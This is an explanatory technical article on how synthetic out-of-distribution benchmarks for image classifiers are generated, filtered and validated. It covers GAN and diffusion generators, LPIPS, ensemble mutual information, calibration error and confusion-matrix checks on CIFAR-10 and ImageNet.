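# Validating synthetic out-of-distribution benchmarks against their training distributions

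## What a synthetic out-of-distribution benchmark claims

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when an image classifier in use receives an input unlike its training data. Researchers measure progress on it with benchmarks, which are collections of images that a good detector should flag. Most benchmarks are photo datasets made for other purposes. Others are synthetic, meaning that a generative model produces the images from the classifier's training data. The makers of a synthetic benchmark state how its images relate to that data. The images may be meant to look like the training images but show none of their classes, or to show the same classes but look different. A score on the benchmark is hard to interpret unless the makers' statement is true, and the score alone does not show whether it is.

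### Detecting what a CIFAR-10 classifier has never seen

CIFAR-10 is a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them airplane, bird and truck, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A classifier is a function, here a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number per class. The softmax function turns these numbers $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$ into probabilities:

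$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The classifier's scores for the possible classes are all positive and sum to one, and the largest is its confidence in its answer. Just before computing these scores, the network represents the image as a long list of values. These lists belong to a feature space, where images that the network treats as similar lie close together. An ensemble is a group of separately trained classifiers whose predictions researchers average or compare.

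A CIFAR-10 classifier's softmax has no output for "none of these", so it spreads its probability over the ten classes even for a photograph of an apple, sometimes putting nearly all of it on one class. A detector is needed to identify such images. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the training set, as the 10,000 test images do, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) describes detection as binary classification, in which the detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score reaches a threshold.

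The usual measure of success is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that the detector ranks a randomly drawn OOD image as more unusual than a randomly drawn ID image. Guessing gives 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

Computing an AUROC for OOD detection requires a set of OOD images, but there are infinitely many possible OOD inputs. In *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues (2022) describe the general practice of letting one proxy dataset represent all the rest. Their results show how much the AUROC depends on the proxy. They trained an ensemble of five networks on CIFAR-10 and scored images by how widely the averaged prediction spread over the classes. The AUROC was 97.52% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, so the ensemble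 misranked about one in 40 pairs of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images. It was 91.42% (about one pair in 12) on CIFAR-100, which has small photographs of a hundred other classes, and 85.67% (about one in 7) on a set they generated from CIFAR-10.

Better detectors have not removed the spread. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector built on CLIP, a model trained on captioned images. With CIFAR-10 as ID data, the paper reports 100.00% on the handwritten digits of MNIST and 99.97% on SVHN, but 91.81% on CIFAR-100. Scores on the two digit datasets are so close to 100% that they leave almost no room to show whether one good detector is better than another.

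A badly chosen proxy can also hide a failure completely. In *Can We Ignore Labels In Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) point out that when ID and OOD images come from different datasets, they hardly overlap, so a detector can separate them by features that have nothing to do with class. They built a harder test by randomly dividing the classes of a single dataset into ID and OOD. Detectors trained without labels, which do well on the common dataset pairs, failed this test. This is a good reason to want OOD images that resemble the training data.

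### Meaning and appearance

Mukhoti and colleagues (ICCV workshop, 2023) proposed defining OOD sets by their relation to the training data. They distinguish semantic similarity, the extent to which images show the same classes or concepts as the training data, from perceptual similarity, the extent to which they look like it. Each can be high or low, which gives four cases.

| Kind of set | Same classes as the training data? | Looks like the training data? | Example for CIFAR-10 |
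|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Yes | Yes | A test photograph of a truck |
| Shifted | Yes | No | A truck under heavy distortion |
| Near-OOD | No | Yes | Truck-like patches that form no recognisable object |
| Far-OOD | No | No | A house number |

In symbols, let $x$ be an image and $y$ its class. All three kinds of OOD set have a different distribution of images, $p_{\text{train}}(x) \neq p_{\text{ood}}(x)$. Under a shift the relation between image and class survives:

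$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) = p_{\text{ood}}(y \mid x)$$

For unseen classes it does not:

$$p_{\text{train}}(y \mid x) \neq p_{\text{ood}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ describes the image's correct label, not the classifier's softmax output. Mukhoti and colleagues require that a near-OOD image's most probable label lie outside the training classes, which a softmax over ten classes cannot represent. Any classifier-based test of this condition is therefore indirect.

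The conditions also don't distinguish the near set from the far set, since both break the same equation. The two sets differ in appearance, but for appearance the formulas specify only that the distributions differ, not by how much or in what respect. Mukhoti and colleagues concede that a single distance between images can hardly capture both kinds of similarity, and they trained their image generators with a separate term for each.

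### Other meanings of "near"

The definition of the shifted case is fairly settled. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the same condition using the statistical term, covariate shift. Researchers agree less on what "near" means.

The main rival usage comes from *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a shared code base and set of benchmarks. It calls a set near-OOD if the set differs from the ID data only in having new classes (semantic shift), and far-OOD if there is also an obvious change of domain, such as digits in place of photographs. *COOkeD* (2025) uses the same definitions, which are close to those in the table above but omit the shifted sets. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts a blurry dog as in-distribution for a classifier that knows dogs, because the classifier should still recognise it. Valdenegro-Toro instead treats dogs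 that look very different from those in the training set as OOD.

OpenOOD also assigns datasets to its groups by judgement. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet in the near group because both show specific objects, and put digits, textures and scenes in the far group. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) call such groupings "fixed semantic heuristics" in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They instead measured distances between datasets using CLIP features, and SVHN, which is in OpenOOD v1.5's far group for CIFAR-10, landed in a middle group.

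"Near" can also mean hard to detect. Zhang and colleagues treat near and far as equivalent to hard and easy. ImageNet's thousand classes make nearness of meaning ambiguous, so they sorted its OOD sets by how well detectors performed on them. Mukhoti and colleagues object that this leaves no way to measure nearness independently of the model. The objection seems right to me, because a label that means "hard for today's detectors" describes the detectors as much as the images.

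A "far" dataset can also be harder to detect than a "near" one. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* reports that the CLIP-based detector had a lower AUROC on Places365, a "far" set of scenes (97.61%), than on the "near" Tiny ImageNet (98.45%). By false-positive rate, however, Tiny ImageNet was the harder of the two.

Other papers define near-OOD data more loosely. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses only semantic closeness, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes near-OOD points only as "similar in some way".

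Papers disagree about whether Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, is near-OOD or far-OOD for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Yang and colleagues class it as near because the two datasets have similar background styles, and *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) still lists it that way. Valdenegro-Toro lists it as far, in a table based on the OpenOOD paper itself. It is clearly far if judged by difficulty, since the four networks that Mukhoti and colleagues trained on MNIST detected it with AUROCs of about 99%, against 65% to 73% for the near-OOD set they generated from MNIST. In their two-by-two scheme, the classes are plainly new, but whether the appearance is also new depends on how much weight the dark background gets relative to the shapes in front of it.

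### Why the score cannot validate the benchmark

Near-OOD and shifted sets call for different scores. A detector should flag near-OOD images, so AUROC suits them. A shifted image still has a correct label among the training classes, so researchers can check the classifier's answer and ask whether its confidence was justified. The expected calibration error (ECE) does this by sorting predictions into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

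$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total. If a classifier is right on 60% of the images for which it reports 90% confidence, the bin containing those images contributes a gap of 30 percentage points, weighted by its share of all the images.

Mukhoti and colleagues found ECEs of about 50% to 56% for six network architectures on shifted CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10-C, which applies corruptions such as blur and noise to the CIFAR-10 test images, the average ECEs were 12% to 18% at the highest intensity. They present the gap as evidence that their shift is a harder test than CIFAR-10-C.

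When a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Confidence cannot exceed 100%, so an ECE of 50% means an accuracy of at most 50%. Mukhoti and colleagues report this kind of overconfidence for their shifted ImageNet images. If it also holds for CIFAR-10, each network mislabels roughly half or more of the shifted images. But the ECE would be the same whether the images still show trucks that the networks fail to recognize, which is what the benchmark is meant to expose, or the distortion has destroyed the trucks and made the "correct" labels wrong.

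A low AUROC on a near-OOD set is also ambiguous. The detector may have missed images of classes outside CIFAR-10, or the set may be contaminated with images of CIFAR-10 classes, which the detector correctly accepted.

### Two claims and their reference points

Each kind of benchmark therefore depends on one claim about meaning and one about appearance, and either can fail while the other holds. A near-OOD set whose images show the training classes is ID data mislabeled as OOD. If its images look nothing like the training data, it is a far-OOD set and probably an easy one. If the images in a shifted set no longer show the training classes, the set is far-OOD, and a calibration error computed from its original labels is meaningless. A shifted set whose appearance has barely changed is close to an ordinary test set.

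Mukhoti and colleagues checked the two claims separately on CIFAR-10. To check meaning, they ran an ensemble of six networks on the generated images and compared its predictions with the assigned labels in a confusion matrix. To check appearance, they computed the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images in the feature space of the Inception-v3 network. A lower FID means the sets are more similar.

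Both results need to be compared with results for datasets already known to be in or out of distribution, because FID has no natural threshold below which two datasets "look alike", and an ensemble makes some errors even on ordinary photographs.

Held-out ID data provide a baseline for both labels and appearance. The six architectures reached accuracies between 93.81% and 96.33% on the CIFAR-10 test set, so they should score near that range on a shifted set whose labels are all still correct and whose images are no harder to classify. For appearance, the baseline is the distance between the training set and the test set, since two finite samples from one distribution will not match exactly.

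Familiar OOD sets provide a scale for judging how far a synthetic set is from its training distribution. Mukhoti and colleagues compared the FID of their near-OOD images with those of SVHN and CIFAR-100, and the FID of their shifted images with those of every CIFAR-10-C corruption at full intensity. CIFAR-100 is the more demanding comparison for a near-OOD set, because SVHN's house numbers look little like CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles.

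Ordinary generated images are needed for comparison because a generator can leave traces in its images, whatever they depict. Mukhoti and colleagues included samples from BigGAN, an image generator, trained on CIFAR-10 in the normal way. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence that such traces matter. It tested whether detectors could tell real photographs from pictures made with BigGAN and the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion, which by design showed only ImageNet's own classes. With a vision transformer as the classifier, softmax confidence alone gave an AUROC of 64.78%, and the best existing detection score reached 77.84%. A detector that flags a synthetic near-OOD set may therefore be responding partly to the generator, and only a comparison with ordinary generated images can indicate how much.

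## How the datasets are generated and filtered

Mukhoti and colleagues trained their near-OOD and shifted generators with the same two extra terms, one for appearance and one for meaning, but reversed the signs between the generators. They then filtered out near-OOD images on which the members of an ensemble disagreed too little or too much. Researchers building newer benchmarks use diffusion models and have had to work out how much of an image's strangeness comes from the intended shift and how much from the generator.

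### Measuring appearance with LPIPS

Comparing two images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to how similar they look. Blurring a photograph barely changes its pixel values but is obvious to the eye. Mukhoti and colleagues therefore used LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity), which passes both images through a network already trained to classify photographs and compares the activations inside it. *E-LPIPS* (2019), which proposes a more robust variant, gives the formula:

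$$d(x_1, x_2) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{i,j} \left\| w_l \odot \left(\hat f^{\,l}_{ij}(x_1) - \hat f^{\,l}_{ij}(x_2)\right) \right\|_2^2$$

Here $\hat f^{\,l}_{ij}(x)$ is the vector of activations at position $(i,j)$ of layer $l$, rescaled to unit length. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, $w_l$ holds one weight per feature, and $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Identical images have a distance of 0.

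The weights in LPIPS come from human judgments. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed people a 64 by 64 pixel patch with two distorted copies and asked which copy was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 judgments. They kept the patches small so that the answers would depend more on low-level similarity and less on what the picture showed, which suits a measure of appearance. LPIPS still depends partly on what the picture shows, because its features come from networks trained to recognise objects.

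Minimising LPIPS is safer than maximising it. *Structured Uncertainty Similarity Score (SUSS)* (2025) points out that learned metrics like LPIPS react to perturbations people cannot perceive, so a generator rewarded for a large LPIPS can increase its reward partly through changes nobody would notice. Mukhoti and colleagues found signs of a similar problem when they scaled their learned ImageNet shift and a set of standard corruptions to the same total pixel change. Their shift had a high LPIPS, and they concluded that the generator seemed to have optimised distance in a network's feature space, which does not show that the images look very different to a person.

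Newer metrics are not clearly better for this purpose. *CLPIPS* (2026) reports that the rival metric DreamSim beats LPIPS in some semantic settings, and that all such metrics still fall short of human judgment. Greater sensitivity to semantics may not help here, because the aim is to measure appearance separately from meaning.

### Measuring meaning with ensemble disagreement

For meaning, Mukhoti and colleagues used the mutual information (MI) of an ensemble. If $p_t(y \mid x)$ is the softmax output of member $t$, and $\bar p(y \mid x)$ is the average over all $T$ members, then

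$$\text{MI}(x) = H[\bar p(y \mid x)] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H[p_t(y \mid x)], \qquad H[p] = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 when all the probability is on one class and largest when it is spread evenly across the classes. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. MI is high when each member puts most of its probability on one class, but that class differs between members.

Three cases with two members and two classes show how it behaves:

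| Members' predictions | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01), both wrong | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

In the top row, the average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with entropy $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. Each member's entropy is $-0.9 \ln 0.9 - 0.1 \ln 0.1 \approx 0.325$, which leaves an MI of about 0.37. The middle row has the same average prediction, but its members don't disagree. *JUCAL* (2026) draws the same contrast between members that are all undecided and members that are confident in different classes. In the bottom row, both members make the same error, and MI is as low as it would be if both were right.

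Using MI as a measure of meaning relies on the empirical premise that separately trained networks agree on ID inputs and diverge as inputs move away from the training distribution. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026) states this premise directly. The premise holds on average. In *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026), an ordinary ensemble had 3.2 times as much MI on OOD inputs as on ID inputs, though its members also disagreed on some ID inputs.

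Ensemble disagreement can also fail to reveal errors. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained members converged to nearly the same function and kept agreeing under a shift that increased their errors. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that replace engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members produce low uncertainty estimates even when their shared prediction is wrong. Neither paper is about image classifiers, but the arithmetic in the bottom row of the table is the same for any ensemble. Mukhoti and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by giving each member a different architecture, but all the members learned from the same training set, so they may still rely on the same shortcuts.

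### Two objectives with opposite signs

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) generate the images. In a GAN, a discriminator $D$ learns to distinguish real images from generated ones, while a generator $G$ learns to produce images that $D$ classifies as real. Mukhoti and colleagues added LPIPS and MI terms to the generator's objective and left the discriminator's unchanged.

For shifted sets they used Pix2Pix, a GAN that takes an image $x$ and returns an altered version of it. The altered image inherits the label of the original. The generator minimises

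$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(x, G(x,z)))\big] - \lambda_p\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{LPIPS}(x, G(x,z))\big] + \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{MI}(G(x,z))\big]$$

where $z$ is random noise and $\lambda_p$ and $\lambda_s$ set the strength of the two added terms. Training therefore pushes LPIPS up and MI down. After a search over values they chose $\lambda_p = 2$ and $\lambda_s = 1$ for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

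For near-OOD sets the generator starts from noise alone, with no source image, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1 - D(G(z)))\big] + \lambda_p\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{LPIPS}(x, G(z))\big] - \lambda_s\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{MI}(G(z))\big]$$

The generator is a small GAN called DCGAN for MNIST and BigGAN for the other datasets. The images are pooled from all the generators produced by fixing $\lambda_p$ at 1 and varying $\lambda_s$ from 0.5 to 3 in steps of 0.25.

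The meaning term in the shifted objective contains no label, so it rewards any agreement among the members. If the generator alters an image of a truck until every network confidently classifies it as a ship, MI is close to 0 and the term is satisfied. A term that penalised departures from the original label would have matched the definition of a shifted set more closely. Mukhoti and colleagues expected low MI to produce confident mistakes, but the objective does not ensure that the labels survive, so later checks have to establish that they do.

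The appearance term in the near-OOD objective is looser than it seems. A generated image has no original to compare it with, and Mukhoti and colleagues do not specify which training image $x$ they pair it with. If the pairing is random, the term pulls the generated image's features towards the training set's average features, because the expected squared distance to a random point is smallest at the mean. In that case, only the discriminator pushes the image to resemble an actual photograph.

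### What the MI filter keeps and discards

Mukhoti and colleagues next measured the ensemble's MI on the generated images and kept only those whose MI fell within an interval. They set the lower limit at the smallest value that minimised the overlap with real validation images, to exclude images that "coincide with" the training distribution. The upper limit is always 0.4 higher and excludes images that are too dissimilar from it.

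| Training data | Members in the ensemble | Largest possible MI (nats) | Interval kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 1.39 | 0.1 to 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 1.79 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| ImageNet | 3 | 1.10 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

MI measures how much a prediction reveals about which of the $T$ members made it, so it can be at most $\ln T$. The same MI interval therefore covers a different part of the possible range for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. An MI of 0.8 is 45% of the maximum with six members but 73% with three.

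If all six CIFAR-10 networks are fully confident, each network's entropy is 0 and MI depends only on how their predictions split. When five choose one class and the sixth chooses another, MI is 0.45 and the filter keeps the image. It rejects a four-to-two split, where MI is 0.64 and just too high, and an image that each network assigns to a different class, where MI is 1.79. Less confident networks can split more evenly and still fall inside the interval. For example, if three networks give two classes probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and the other three give them (0.1, 0.9), MI is 0.37. These figures assume nats, as Mukhoti and colleagues do not state the base of their logarithm.

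The filter thus selects images on which the networks moderately disagree, whether or not the images show a new class. It keeps an unusual truck that divides the networks, which contaminates the set because trucks are a CIFAR-10 class. It discards any image that contains no CIFAR-10 object but that all six networks mistake for, say, a frog. Such an image would be a valid near-OOD example, and an important one, because a detector based on ensemble disagreement would miss it too. The filter also discards images that leave every network equally undecided.

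The entropy of the average prediction is never smaller than MI, so every CIFAR-10 image that passes the filter has an entropy of at least 0.2 under the filtering ensemble. A detector that scores images by ensemble entropy may therefore detect the remaining images more easily than the discarded ones. The later check on meaning does little to correct for this because it used newly trained networks of the same six architectures.

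### Graded shifts from a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise from a random starting image in many small steps, usually guided by a text prompt. It can produce a shift that someone has specified, such as snow, whereas the Pix2Pix generator produces shifts that no one has specified. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model, to build a benchmark of shifted ImageNet images.

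The first test used images with no shift, generated for 100 ImageNet classes with the prompt "A picture of a" followed by the class name. The FID between these images and ImageNet was 33.8, and an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 classified only 68% of them correctly. Part of the difference is that the images Stable Diffusion generates for a class name need not match what ImageNet includes in that class.

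To narrow the gap, they used textual inversion, as *Dataset Interfaces* (Vendrow, Jain and colleagues, 2023) had done. The method freezes the diffusion model and learns a new "word" for each class, a vector in the model's text space. It adjusts this vector until prompts containing the word help the model predict the noise added to that class's ImageNet photographs. With these words in the prompts, the FID fell to 27.1 and the accuracy rose to 74%. The images were closer to ImageNet but still distinguishable from it.

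The shifts come from small add-ons to the model's weights called LoRA adapters. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights, the adapted model uses

$$\theta^* = \theta + s \cdot \theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

where the scale $s$ controls the strength of the shift. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate adapter for each of 100 classes and 14 shifts, eight of them styles such as cartoon or tattoo and six of them weather such as snow or fog. They generated images at six scales from 0 to 2.5. At each scale they reused the same random seeds and left the adapter off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, when the model lays out the scene. Each snowy fox therefore has a counterpart without snow in much the same pose.

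Larger scales usually produced stronger shifts. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of images at scale 1, 49% at 1.5, 76% at 2 and 84% at 2.5. Most images at scale 1 are therefore hard to distinguish from unshifted ones, so good accuracy at that scale is weak evidence that a classifier is robust.

A strong adapter can also destroy the object. To remove such images, Dünkel and colleagues computed four similarity scores. Two use CLIP to compare the image with a text prompt, which names only the class in one score and both the class and the shift in the other. The other two compare the image with its unshifted counterpart, one using features from CLIP and the other using features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. They dropped an image if at least two scores flagged it. None of the scores uses a network trained on ImageNet, because a filter resembling the classifiers under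 test might remove the images those classifiers find hard, a risk the MI filter does not guard against.

On labelled images, the combined filter caught 88% of those that had lost their class and wrongly removed 12% of those that had not. A filter using CLIP text similarity alone caught 90% but wrongly removed 36%. Wrong removals matter as much as misses, because keeping images that have lost their class makes a classifier look less robust than it is, and removing difficult but valid ones makes it look more robust. These error rates come from only two shifts, snow and cartoon style. Human annotators labelled only the difficult images, about 2,700 of them, and classifiers, some of them trained on ImageNet, labelled the easy ones.

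Dünkel and colleagues generated 420,000 images but kept only 192,168 (46%) after filtering, partly because they required each seed to pass at every scale. In a final check, people judged three of 300 sampled images to be outside their class, a rate of 1% (95% interval roughly 0.2% to 3%).

### Steering a generator with the classifier itself

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GOOD*, steer a diffusion model away from the training distribution during sampling. They start from a prompt naming an ID class, so that the image begins near the training data. At each denoising step they push it in a direction that raises an anomaly score computed by an ID classifier. One such score is the energy,

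$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the classifier's raw output for class $k$. Energy is high when all the outputs are low. The alternative score is the distance from the image's features to their $k$-th nearest neighbour among the training images. Larger steps produce stranger images, and Gao and colleagues mix 25 combinations of step sizes to cover a range. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) also uses the energy score to guide a diffusion model, in its case one that repaints existing ID images.

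Both methods make outliers for training a detector, not for benchmarking one, so their images need less validation than test images would. Training outliers are useful if the detector improves on other data, even when some of them still show an ID class, whereas a wrongly labelled test image directly corrupts the score. Gao and colleagues' images also drift in style, domain and content together as the steps grow, so the method does not separate appearance from meaning. Using these images as a test set would favour energy-based detectors, because the images were chosen to have high energy.

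### Unshifted images from the same generator

Generated images differ from photographs even without an added shift, so a benchmark needs a control set of unshifted in-distribution images made by the same generator with the same settings and filter. The effect of the shift can then be measured by comparing results on the shifted and unshifted generated images.

Vendrow and colleagues show what can go wrong without this control. They asked Stable Diffusion for photographs of a plate in the grass, and an ImageNet classifier recognised only 2% of them. When they instead used a learned word for ImageNet's plates, accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it, so the grass was not the main problem. ImageNet's plates usually hold food, while Stable Diffusion's were almost all empty. When Vendrow and colleagues generated empty plates with the learned word, accuracy dropped to 6%. Unshifted images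 from the plain prompt would have revealed the problem, because those plates were almost all empty too.

Omitting the control can also make a shift look too mild. In CNS-Bench, a ResNet-50's accuracy on the filtered images fell from 91% at scale 0 to 72% at scale 2.5, a loss of about 19 points. Dünkel and colleagues measured their accuracy drops from scale 0. If they had measured from the network's 80.2% accuracy on ImageNet's real validation images, the loss would have been only 8 points. Some of the discrepancy arises because the real images cover all 1,000 classes and the generated ones only 100.

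The problem persists with current generators. *GenSyn10* (Khan, Anwar and Hassan, 2026) recreated the ten CIFAR-10 classes with three recent models, FLUX.2-dev, HunyuanImage-3.0 and Qwen-Image-2512, and shrank the images to CIFAR-10's size. Their FID to CIFAR-10 was 35.17. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 93.66% on real test images to 84.73% on the generated ones, and that of a DenseNet-121 fell from 94.06% to 86.39%. The strongest network, a Swin transformer, fell only from 98.83% to 96.86%. A fifth of the prompts specified difficult views, blur or partial occlusion, so not all of the loss is due to the generators.

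The control has to come from the same generator because traces vary between generators. Khan and colleagues trained networks to distinguish CIFAR-10 photographs from their generated images, with 97% to 99.9% accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 79% and 96% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, a generator not used in training.

Mukhoti and colleagues applied part of this control by including ordinary BigGAN samples in the FID comparison for their near-OOD set. The matching test for a detector is its AUROC between near-OOD images and ordinary BigGAN samples. If this is much lower than its AUROC between near-OOD images and real photographs, the detector was relying partly on traces of the generator. For the shifted set, the equivalent control would be images from a Pix2Pix model trained without the LPIPS and MI terms. Mukhoti and colleagues did not include this control, though they compared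 their shifted images with standard corruptions and, for ImageNet, with existing shifted datasets such as ImageNet-Sketch.

A matched control cancels only the generator traces that shifted and unshifted images share, and an adapter at full strength may add its own defects. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always attribute a failure to the intended shift. The control images' labels also need checking, because HunyuanImage-3.0 sometimes produced bulls when prompted for bullfrogs.

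## Testing meaning with an ensemble's predictions and confusion matrix

A generator's objective and filter are meant to produce a certain kind of image but don't guarantee it, so a separate test must check what the finished images show. The confusion-matrix test is cheap because it uses classifiers trained only on ID data and needs no human annotators. It suits shifted sets better than near-OOD sets, because a classifier can recognise one of its own classes but cannot confirm that all of them are absent.

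### The check on CIFAR-10

The ensemble predicts the class with the highest average probability. Entry $N_{ij}$ of the confusion matrix counts the images with assigned label $i$ for which the ensemble predicts class $j$. Dividing each entry by its row total gives $C_{ij}$, the share of images labelled $i$ that the ensemble predicts as class $j$. Images whose label matches the prediction are counted on the diagonal, and their share of all images is the accuracy. Most counts should lie on the diagonal for a shifted set that keeps its labels, and off it for a near-OOD set that no longer shows the training classes.

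Mukhoti and colleagues produced confusion matrices for the CIFAR-10 test set, its shifted version and the near-OOD set, using an ensemble of six convolutional networks: DenseNet-121, ResNet-50, ResNet-110, VGG-16, Wide-ResNet-28-10 and Inception-v3. The ensemble's predictions "broadly match the correct labels" on shifted images but are mostly incorrect for every class on near-OOD images. The description gives no accuracy for either set, so the size of the difference is unclear.

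The label of a near-OOD image is probably the class that the generator received as input. Mukhoti and colleagues do not state where the label comes from, and the image has no source photograph to inherit one from. Their formula gives the generator only random noise, but BigGAN normally takes a class as well. In the preprint, they also show near-OOD ImageNet images under class names and describe them as patches of the original class in an odd order.

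If so, the off-diagonal result means that the generator no longer reliably produces the class it was given. The result would mean nothing if the labels were arbitrary, because even an ensemble that classified every image perfectly would match random labels on ten equally common classes only 10% of the time.

### Two matrices with little on the diagonal

An invented example with three classes and 90 images per class shows why the off-diagonal entries should be examined closely. In the first matrix, for each label, the ensemble assigns nearly all the images to one other class.

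| Assigned label | Predicted airplane | Predicted bird | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 3 | 84 | 3 |
| Bird | 3 | 3 | 84 |
| Truck | 84 | 3 | 3 |

In the second, the predictions have nothing to do with the labels.

| Assigned label | Predicted airplane | Predicted bird | Predicted truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Bird | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Truck | 30 | 30 | 30 |

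Accuracy is 3% in the concentrated matrix and 33% in the even one, the same as guessing among three classes. A benchmark maker who looked only at the diagonal might take both as evidence that the images show none of the three classes, and might even prefer the concentrated matrix for its lower accuracy.

But ordinary photographs would produce the concentrated matrix if someone had mixed up their class names. Renaming "airplane" to "bird", "bird" to "truck" and "truck" to "airplane" raises the accuracy to 84 in 90, or 93%. No renaming raises the even matrix's accuracy above 33%. A simple check is therefore to find the one-to-one renaming that puts the most images on the diagonal. If the resulting accuracy is close to that on real test images, the set probably consists of relabelled ID images.

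The spread of each row is also useful. The exponential of a row's entropy measures this spread as the effective number of classes among the row's predictions. It is about 1.3 for every row of the concentrated matrix and 3 for every row of the even one.

A concentration of errors in particular wrong classes does not by itself prove relabelling, because networks also make concentrated errors on distorted images whose labels are correct. *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) compared people with networks on photographs of 16 classes under 12 kinds of distortion. For rows of the confusion matrix, it measured how far the share of errors in the most frequent wrong class exceeded the share expected from diffuse errors. The excess was 0.281 for the networks and 0.086 for people. On the full ImageNet validation set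 with corruptions, the errors of three networks fell on roughly 4 to 24 effective classes, compared with about 46 for a diffuse reference with the same error rates.

The confusion matrix's columns help to separate the two explanations. Relabelling sends each class to a different column, as in the concentrated example, whereas a distortion that makes everything look like a frog sends many classes to the frog column. Caglar and colleagues found something in between, with errors gathering in several classes that changed from one distortion to the next. Their asymmetry measures compare $C_{ij}$ with $C_{ji}$, so they would detect the cycle in the example but miss a plain swap of "airplane" and "bird", while a search over renamings detects both.

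The even confusion matrix is also ambiguous, because either unrecognisable patches or good photographs with randomly shuffled labels could produce it. The networks' agreement and confidence on each image might distinguish the two cases.

### The missing "none of these"

The confusion matrix for a CIFAR-10 ensemble has only ten columns, one for each class, so an image of anything else must be assigned to one of those classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that a classifier trained only on ID classes cannot be expected to recognise OOD images, because its training does not reward learning the features that distinguish them.

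The paper illustrates this with a ResNet-18 trained on the airplane, cat and truck classes of CIFAR-10. Dogs were a new class, but their features overlapped heavily with those of cats. A detector based on distance from the training features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. In a confusion matrix, most of the dogs would probably fall in the cat column. If the benchmark maker had labelled them "cat", they would count as matches, and a valid near-OOD set would fail the test.

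Adding networks does not give the classifier an option for inputs outside the ID classes. An ensemble's disagreement reflects uncertainty about which ID label is right, and that uncertainty shrinks as the ID training set grows, whether or not OOD inputs exist. In the paper's three-class experiment, which represented this uncertainty with a distribution over the classifier's last layer, OOD detection worsened as the training set grew. A larger training set can therefore improve classification of the ID classes while making new classes harder to detect.

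Adding an explicit class for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs helps only if its training examples resemble the OOD inputs that appear later. The paper trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "unseen" class. The network handled bottles and cans well but failed on animals such as hamsters and mice, which are closer to the in-distribution (ID) classes. Training classifiers on the OOD set itself avoids this mismatch, but it is a different kind of test.

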